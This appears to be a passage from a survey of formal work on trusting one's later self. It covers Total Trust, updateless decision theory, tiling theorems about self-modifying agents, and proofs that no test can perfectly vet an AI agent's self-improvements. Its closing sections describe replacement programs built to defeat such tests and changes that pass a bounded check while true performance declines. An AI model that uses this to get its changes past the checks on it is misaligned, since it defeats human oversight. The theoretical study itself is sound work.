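| The woman at the clock, for beliefs about the hand | Fails | Holds | Fails |
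| The person who reads evidence backwards, for A | Fails | Holds | Fails |

Dorst and colleagues also give a test that does not require checking every quantity. The present credences must be a weighted average of the possible later sets of credences. Each of those sets must be an average of the credences the later self would have if told which set was hers and the other sets she thinks might be hers. After tails, the coin agent would become certain of tails if told her credences, and the only other set she thinks possible gives heads a credence of 1. Her actual credences are an equal mixture of the two, so she passes.

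When the hand is at 20, the clock viewer would become certain of that position if told her own credences. The other sets of credences she thinks she might have are those for positions 19 and 21, which give some probability to 18 and 22 respectively. She has ruled out 18 and 22, so her credences cannot be a mixture that includes either set. That leaves only certainty of 20. The problem arises because she is certain the hand is not at 18 but not certain that she is certain of it, since she could not rule out 18 if the hand were at 19.

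### Accuracy, and trust on one subject

Dorst and colleagues prove that a person will leave a decision to her later self if she expects the later self's opinions to be more accurate on enough different measures of accuracy. If one extends the penalties in Huttegger's argument for Reflection to estimates of any quantity, Total Trust holds for a quantity exactly when the present self either is certain that the later estimate will be the same as her own or expects it to do better under every such penalty.

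Expecting to become more accurate by a single penalty is not enough to justify letting the later self decide. The following case simplifies one of their examples, which they owe to Richard Pettigrew. A woman is 20 percent confident that she left the stove on. If she did, she will be certain of it by noon. If she didn't, worry will have raised her confidence to 40 percent. Measured by squared error, her expected penalty falls from 0.16 now to 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 at noon, so she expects to become more accurate. But suppose she would lose 30 points by going home and save 100 if the stove is on. At noon she will go home in either case, because her confidence will be above 30 percent. The expected value of this is now 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10, so she currently thinks it better to stay. By a penalty that depended mainly on which side of 0.3 her credence was on, she would expect her noon credence to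 be worse than her present one.

Dorst and colleagues see this as some reason to allow many measures of accuracy. Someone who thinks squared error is the only correct measure must accept that a later self can be more accurate in expectation and still make worse decisions.

People also rarely trust anyone on every subject. Dorst and colleagues mention trusting a future self about how busy she will be next month, but not about how much one should work today. A person can trust her later self on a single question and still violate Reflection, even if the later self knows her own credences perfectly. Suppose a forecaster faces four equally likely kinds of day. On one it rains and she is certain of rain, and on another it stays dry and she is certain of that. On the other two she gives rain 60 percent, and it rains on one of them.

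When the forecaster announces 60 percent, it rains only half the time, so Reflection fails. But the probability of rain is 2/3 given that she announces at least 60 percent, and 1/3 given that she announces at most 60 percent. Total Trust therefore holds for rain, and someone whose options depend only on the rain would do well to let her choose. A bet that wins 45 cents if it rains and loses 55 cents if it doesn't has an expected value of −5 cents for someone who decides alone. The forecaster would accept it on three of the four kinds of day, for an expected gain of nearly 9 cents. But one should not let her decide on a bet that counts only on days when she says 60 percent.

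### The logical inductors' Self-Trust theorem

The inequality for a single proposition looks almost the same as the Self-Trust theorem for logical inductors. In both, roughly speaking, the present credence is at least p given a later credence above p. But every logical inductor satisfies Self-Trust in the long run, up to a vanishing error and with no guarantee for any particular day. Total Trust is an exact condition that a particular later self may fail to meet, so the woman at the party can use it to conclude that she should not leave her decisions to a self on LSQ. Dorst and colleagues also assume coherent credences over a finite set of possibilities, whereas a logical inductor is still computing which statements follow from which.

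Total Trust covers every quantity, while Self-Trust is stated for sentences. This difference matters less than it seems to, because the theorem No Expected Net Update under Conditionals applies to any quantity X between 0 and 1 and allows a weight that depends on later prices. If the weight rises gradually as the later estimate of X passes a threshold t, the theorem yields the same kind of inequality for X.

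The gradual threshold matters more. Suppose the later self can pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence "the later price of this sentence will be below 0.5" is true. She buys if her price is 0.5 or more, but then the sentence is false, so she loses 50 cents every time she buys. The present self thinks there is about an even chance that she will buy, and so expects to lose about 25 cents by leaving the decision to her. This loss does not shrink over time, even though Self-Trust holds. If she instead bought a fraction of the ticket that rose from nothing at a price of 0.50 to the whole ticket at 0.52, she would buy almost none of it and the loss would disappear.

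A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs does not always justify trust in choices based on them. This justification can fail when a tiny difference in price determines the choice and the outcome depends on that same difference.

### A later self with clearer values

All these results assume that the later self wants what the present self wants. London and Mohseni ask whether waiting is also worthwhile when one expects to understand one's own values better later. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see only two options, to share it or to fight over it. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds, and the baker realises that he wants the rind. There turn out to be several ways to share the orange, one of which gives each of them what they most want.

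Suppose the arborist now values sharing at 5 points and the baker will agree to any division. She expects that after some thought she will value one way of sharing at 8 and another at 2. If she agrees to share without thinking, she is equally likely to end up with either, which is why she values sharing at 5. If she thinks first, she can choose the one worth 8.

The general argument rests on what London and Mohseni call the Refinement Reflection Principle. Let A be the option that looks best now, and suppose that thinking will divide it into two versions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will then give them, and q the probability she will give to the version worth u₁, given that she does A. The principle is

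U₀(A) = Exp₀(q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂)

Her present value for A must equal her expected later value for it. The larger of u₁ and u₂ is never less than their weighted average, and it is greater if they differ and q is neither 0 nor 1. So if she thinks they might differ, the best version has a higher expected value than A has now. Free refinement is therefore strictly valuable, while Good's free evidence may have no value.

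Thinking takes time, so she should stop when she expects the next round to gain less than the time is worth. If successive rounds would gain 3 points, then 1.5, then 0.75, and the time for each is worth 1 point, she should stop after two rounds. London and Mohseni show that refinement may also settle a conflict between values that she cannot weigh against each other. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and kinder than staying silent. But the finer options may present the same conflict.

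The size of the gain depends on what would happen without the extra thought. If the arborist agreed to share and worked out the details while cutting the fruit, she might have a 90 percent chance of getting the better version anyway. Sharing would then be worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 to her, and thinking first would add only 0.6. Anyone who can leave the details open can therefore get much of the benefit that, according to the theorem, comes from refining now.

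A more serious difficulty is that the Refinement Reflection Principle, like the expectation form of Reflection, constrains only an average. It rules out a change that the agent expects to make A more or less valuable overall, but not one that moves value from one version of A to the other. Suppose the arborist expects to think with the baker, who could persuade her that she wants the rind. She may still expect to value one version at 8 and the other at 2, with an average of 5. The theorem still implies a gain of 3, but measured by the values she will have after the conversation. If the persuasion reverses the two values, she will choose the version worth only 2 by the standards she would have reached alone.

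To rule this out, the arborist would need a principle closer to Total Trust, under which she has reason to value a version at 8 or more now if she will value it that highly later. London and Mohseni avoid the problem by limiting their results to changes that make an agent's existing commitments more precise, and set aside experiences that transform what someone wants. The arborist cannot easily tell beforehand which kind of change she faces, because she has not yet thought of the versions she would have to compare.

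## Trusting a later self's decisions as well as its beliefs (2025–2026)

If the baker might change what the arborist wanted, the arborist had a reason not to leave the choice to her later self. But a person can have a reason to bind her later self even if her wants will stay the same, she will learn only truths, and she will condition on them perfectly.

### Counterfactual mugging

A being called Omega, which predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks a woman for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether she would have paid after heads, and gives her $100 if she would have. She knows all this in advance.

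| Her policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | +$100 | $45 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, she wants to be someone who will pay. After heads, paying would cost her $10 and bring her nothing, so her later self refuses. Omega can predict this, so she would get nothing after tails either. Her earlier self would therefore pay up to $45 for a contract that fines her $20 for refusing.

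Demski and colleagues use these amounts. In the original puzzle, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the amounts are $100 and $10,000, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Nesov's player first hears of the game after she has lost the coin toss, when it is too late to sign anything.

The woman can trust her later beliefs, because "heads" and "tails" form an evidence partition and she will condition on whichever she learns. Reflection therefore holds, and so does Total Trust for any quantity that depends only on the coin. But Good's theorem, like the result of Dorst and colleagues, also assumes that an option's payoff in each possibility does not depend on what the later self would have chosen in the others. If that were true here, her later self could take the bottom row of the table after heads and the top row after tails, and leaving the choice to her later self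 would be worth $50. Omega rules out this combination by making the $100 after tails depend on what she would do after heads.

Paying can be worth more than refusing even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If they were right only 60 percent of the time, paying would be worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = $25, and refusing would be worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = $20.

In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, and then gives her $100 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Always paying earns her $90 for certain, while always refusing earns her nothing. The case for paying is stronger here because she no longer has to accept a loss in one outcome to gain in the other. Yet once the coin has landed, her later self can still reason that keeping the $10 will not change what Omega gives her.

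### Deciding by one's original credences

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes the contract unnecessary. An agent who follows it notices how the coin landed, but still chooses using the credences she had at the start. She pays if the coin lands heads, because paying on heads is part of the policy that was worth $45.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, deals with one observation at a time. On observing o, the agent takes the action a that maximises

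E₀(u | I do a on observing o)

where u is her utility and E₀ is her expected value before she has learned anything. In 2010 Dai introduced UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy π at once by maximising

E₀(u | my policy is π)

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can recommend different actions when an agent must coordinate with herself. Suppose she must press a red or a green button, then has her memory of the press erased and must choose again, knowing that it is the second time. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Under UDT 1.1, she compares whole policies and chooses green both times. Under UDT 1.0, if g is her credence that she presses green on the other occasion, the expected payoff is 10g dollars for green and 5(1 − g) dollars for red. She therefore presses red if g is below 1/3, and because she does press red, she may continue to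 expect it of herself.

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Demski and colleagues call the agent at one moment of decision the trustor and the agent at another the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if, given the chance, she would not prefer to modify the trustee. Trust always depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties tiles if an agent with them trusts her later stages, even though some of the available modifications would remove those properties. The trustor and trustee can also be different agents, such as a person and an AI system.

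Suppose that before the toss, the woman can fit herself with a free device that will make her hand over the $10 if Omega asks. She wants the device if she would otherwise condition on the result of the toss and then do what looks best. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two best known, both tell her to refuse after heads, so an agent who follows either would want to change how she will later decide. A UDT agent would pay anyway and does not need the device.

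Demski and colleagues prove three main theorems of this kind. The first is about UDT 1.1 and assumes Policy Fairness, which means that a policy's value depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Omega is fair in this sense, but a being that fined agents for the programming language they were written in would not be. The theorem needs some such assumption because otherwise the world could penalize agents that stay the same. Under Policy Fairness, fitting the device is worth exactly as much as paying without it. UDT 1.1 compares all the policies, including the one without the device, so it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, though it may be indifferent.

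This agent hardly trusts anyone, because she decides everything she will ever do in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues want a result that respects the Vingean principle, which says that the trustor cannot predict exactly what the trustee will do. UDT 1.0 fits that principle better because its agent makes each choice only when the time comes.

The second theorem covers UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in it also looks at least as good as the action she would take. The two-button case can violate this, because pressing green twice is the best policy, but a single green press looks bad to someone who expects to press red on the other occasion. With both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Behaving the same way without the device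 is equally good overall, so the first action of that policy must look at least as good as fitting the device. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying too, since the agent trusts herself only because of a bold assumption that her decisions are good.

### The third theorem

The third theorem makes the UDT 1.0 agent reason about how her later self will choose. It has five assumptions.

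- **Limited Self-Modification:** a self-modifying action fixes exactly one choice, at some other moment, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** a self-modifying action is worth the same as a harmless imitation of it, given that the agent will make the forced choice anyway. For the woman, the imitation is a dummy device.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** take the best pair of an action now and an action later. If the agent supposes only that her later self will do her part of this pair, whatever it is, she must expect to do at least as well as she would by naming the best pair explicitly.
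- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the later part of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that she follows UDT 1.0, though she may not know what it will recommend.

The proof compares the device with the best ordinary action she could take now, "ordinary" meaning that it modifies nothing.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, fitting the device is worth as much as wearing the dummy and then paying. In the example, that is $45.
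2. This cannot be worth more than the best ordinary action now together with the same later payment.
3. It therefore cannot be worth more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and any action later. In the example, the best pair is to do nothing now and pay later, which is also worth $45.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, she can replace "pay later" with "do the later part of the best pair, whatever that is" without lowering the value.
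5. By Action Coordination, she can replace this description with "do whatever looks best when the time comes".
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, she is already certain that she will do whatever looks best, so supposing it adds nothing. What is left is the value of the best ordinary action now.

The device is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. If the woman's later self will condition on the coin, step 6 fails. She then knows that she will refuse after heads, so doing nothing is worth $0 and the device is worth $45.

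In this theorem, unlike the second, the agent trusts her later self because of how that self decides. In an appendix, Demski and colleagues give an earlier version of the proof that needed a stricter form of coordination, in which knowing one action never changes which other action is best. Ordinary planning breaks that rule, since someone who expects to book a train should plan to go to the station, but if she supposes that she has booked a flight instead, she should go to the airport. Action Coordination allows this if booking the train and going to the station are the best pair of actions and going to the station also looks best by itself.

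### How much the assumptions require

Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest assumption to accept. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The agent need not know what she will do, but she must value her unknown choice at least as highly as she would if she knew what it was.

To see how this can fail, suppose that on a woman's original credences, a journey is worth $60 by train and $50 by bus. Her later self will take whichever has the higher estimate, which is the train. But she has not compared the two yet and thinks she is equally likely to end up on either, so she values "whichever I rate higher" at only $55. A device that forces her to take the train looks $5 better than leaving the choice open, even though her later self would have taken the train anyway. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring her to value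 the unknown choice at $60 or more.

An agent who overrates her later choices also satisfies the assumption. If the woman valued the unknown choice at $80, she would leave the decision to her later self, but valuing it that highly would not make her later self a better judge of journeys. The theorem is about whether an agent wants to change, and an agent who doesn't want to may be mistaken.

A small failure of the assumption does limited damage. In notes called *Tiling Without Omniscience*, Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, points out that the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so if the unknown choice looks worse than it should by at most $5, self-modification can look better by at most $5. Ed also argues that the average error shrinks to zero for an agent who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and keeps trying every combination of actions often enough, but this doesn't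 help someone who must decide only once whether to make a major change to herself.

Demski and colleagues admit that the restrictions on self-modification are severe. The theorem does not cover a pill that made the woman more patient, or a new set of values, because either would affect many choices at once. The device must also be certain to work, and it must act without checking what she was going to do. Demski and colleagues expect that one could relax these limits a good deal, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

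A later paper, "Communication & Trust", removes one of the restrictions. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026), it assumes that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's later reasoning, and drops the special class of actions that are sure to do so. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

The proof also puts one expected value inside another, since the agent estimates how well she will do by following her own estimates. The probabilistic reflection schema allows some reasoning of this kind without contradiction, but no program can compute credences that satisfy it. Steps 5 and 6 raise another difficulty because they rely on what the agent is certain of, which may no longer hold when she supposes something to which she gives zero probability. The steps are therefore safe only for present actions that she thinks she might take, and an agent who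 has already worked out what she will do may give every other action zero probability.

### A poor starting point

An updateless later self makes the choices her earlier self would have wanted, so those choices can only be as good as the credences she started with. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* made this point with a second being, No-mega, who gives money to people who would refuse Omega. Suppose the woman starts with a credence p that No-mega will come instead of Omega and would pay $100. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100p dollars, so she should pay only if p is below 9/29, about 31 percent. If p was 40 percent, she should refuse under UDT even when Omega is in front of her and she is sure that No-mega will never come.

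Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that this is a serious problem for agents that have to learn what world they are in. To learn, they must start by taking many strange possibilities seriously, and UDT lets any of these affect their choices forever. In another of Demski's examples, Omega returns every week to ask for more money, always referring to the same coin toss, and UDT pays every time. By the hundredth week, many people would feel foolish for giving up so much for the sake of a world that never came about.

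Demski suggests that an agent should eventually update on everything it learns, but stay updateless about recent information for long enough to handle problems like counterfactual mugging. One objection is that an agent that knows it will one day stop paying has a reason to bind its later self now. In 2024 Demski could reply that nobody had proved that UDT agents avoid modifying themselves either. The 2025 theorems weaken this reply, but only for agents that meet the theorems' assumptions, and they don't improve a bad starting point.

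UDT does not always ignore evidence, however. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias, for which every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the woman watch some practice tosses. Suppose that after tails, Omega asks only what she would have done on heads *after seeing those same practice tosses*. If her probability of heads is now h, paying is worth

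−10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h

so she should pay if h is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. With every bias equally likely at first, n heads in a row raise the probability of another to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads, h is 9/10 and she pays. After nine it is exactly 10/11, so she is indifferent, and after ten it is 11/12, so she refuses. UDT 1.1 recommends all of this from her original credences. She acts just as she would if she had updated on the practice tosses.

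Suppose instead that Omega considers every series of practice tosses she might have seen, and gives her the $100 after tails with a probability equal to the total chance that she would pay. She should then always pay, regardless of the evidence. For example, ten heads in a row had a probability of 1/11 at the start. Being willing to pay after them costs her 1/11 × 11/12 × $10, or about 83 cents on average. But it raises her chance of getting the $100 after tails by 1/11, and since tails had a probability of 1/2 at the start, this is worth 1/2 × 1/11 × $100, or about $4.55.

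In general, a UDT agent behaves as if she had updated on an observation when her choice after it barely affects how likely other observations are or how well she does after them. A poor starting point then does little harm. Demski and colleagues want the same to be true of an agent that learns by thinking.

### Making thought look like observation

That agent has a much worse starting point, because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent may start out 99 percent sure that a certain digit of π is even, then compute the digit and find that it is odd. If it were updateless about its own calculations, it would keep choosing as if the digit were probably even.

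It is also unclear what such an agent observes. A UDT agent assigns an action to each possible observation, but thinking for an hour changes beliefs without producing a list of learned propositions. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete set of later beliefs as the observation. But on any day, a logical inductor has meaningful prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence stating all of tomorrow's prices is far too long to be among them, so today's inductor has no sensible credence in it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes the same difficulty with van Fraassen's principle, because an agent can't easily consider every set of beliefs it might come to have if each set is as large as its present one.

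Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution in unpublished work called Bayesian Logical Induction, which Demski and colleagues describe. It starts from a logical inductor whose prices obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" each day. The sentences that traders currently buy and sell keep their prices, apart from some rounding that leaves finitely many possible price lists for each day. Traders have not yet reached the very long sentences, so Eisenstat can set their prices without letting anyone exploit the inductor. He requires two things:

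- today's price for a sentence, given that a later price list will be Q, must be its price in Q;
- today's price must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by today's credences in tomorrow's possible lists.

Suppose "N is prime" costs 50 cents today, and tomorrow's list will price it at either 70 or 30 cents. Eisenstat gives each list a probability of 1/2. If the price rises to 70 cents, one can describe the inductor as having conditioned on "tomorrow's list is the 70-cent one". Huttegger used an invented proposition in the same way to represent a glimpse of green cloth as ordinary learning.

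The first requirement is van Fraassen's reflection principle, applied to complete price lists. Eisenstat imposes it even on sentences that refer to their own later price, where it can give the wrong answer. Imposing it there does not break the rules for "and", "or" and "not", because showing that the answer is wrong takes arithmetic.

The requirements are also too weak. An agent can satisfy them by giving probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's. Any change of mind would then be an event the agent had given probability 0, and conditioning does not work on such events. Demski and colleagues suggest further constraints. The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general claim should also believe its instances, even those that take a very long sentence to state. They conjecture that with some version of these constraints,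 UDT 1.0 would work for an agent with logical uncertainty and would tile.

Demski has since made these questions a lower priority. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile at the research mentoring programme MATS, his newer work is about agents that do update. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and asks when the first should trust the second.

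### Testing whether a change is an improvement

An agent could also accept a change to itself only if the change passes a test. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such test can be perfect. They treat an agent as a computer program and give it a very simple true score, which is 1 if the program eventually outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 otherwise. A test is a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement for the current agent, given both programs. A perfect test would accept every replacement with a higher true score than the current agent's, and no others.

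In the proof, the current agent is a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The replacement is a program that runs the test on itself, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) If the test accepts the replacement, the replacement scores 0, which is no improvement. If the test rejects it, it scores 1, so the test has rejected an improvement. The replacement's score depends on the test's result, much as the lamp in the earlier example was on exactly when the man thought it was probably off.

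It doesn't help to ask only for a program that finds one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. The first proposal can be a program that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, and the others can be copies of the current agent. If the search picks the first proposal, that program is no better than the current agent. Otherwise, the first proposal is the only improvement, and the search has missed it.

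Letting the test toss coins and make mistakes up to a third of the time doesn't help either. A computer could try every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict, which would give a perfect test without any randomness. Keeping the test secret makes the program that defeats it harder to write, but such a program still exists. The theorems do not cover a test that consults a human.

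These results set a much higher standard than trust under uncertainty. The guarantee has to hold for every possible replacement, including one designed to defeat the test. Someone deciding whether to rely on a test need only consider the replacements she expects it to face. Suppose she expects it to accept 100 replacements in a year, of which 95 will raise the agent's score on some set of tasks by a point and five will lower it by a point. She expects to gain 90 points by relying on the test, even though she knows that some program would fool it. The standard is still higher even though it allows mistakes up to a third of the time, because that limit applies to each replacement separately, while her 5 percent is an average over the replacements she expects.

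The tiling theorems are also about an agent's own expectations, so a UDT agent may be content with her later self and still be wrong about her. Moser and colleagues, by contrast, ask for a test that is never wrong.

They show that a perfect test is possible if it has a time limit and a fixed number of proposals to consider, because it can then run each program until the limit and compare the results. A replacement that tried to run this test inside itself would run out of time. But the guarantee covers only the bounded score, which counts an answer only if it arrives within the limit.

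A series of changes that pass such a test can make an agent steadily worse. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no self-reference or attempt to cheat. An agent at first gets all ten of its tasks right, but too slowly to count. Each new version gets one more task right quickly enough, but gets another wrong.

| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
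|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| First change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Second change | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Third change | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Fourth change | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Fifth change | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test is right about the bounded score every time, but after five changes the agent gets only half its tasks right.

This example is a problem even for someone who asks only for trust under uncertainty. If she suspects that the proposed changes will be of this kind, then conditional on the bounded score rising by a point, she should expect the true score to fall by a point. Total Trust rules out this kind of mismatch, so she should not leave the decision to this test. A test with a longer time limit would count the slow answers and reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time. They leave open how quickly the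 true score could fall if whoever proposes the changes adapts to the schedule of the longer tests.
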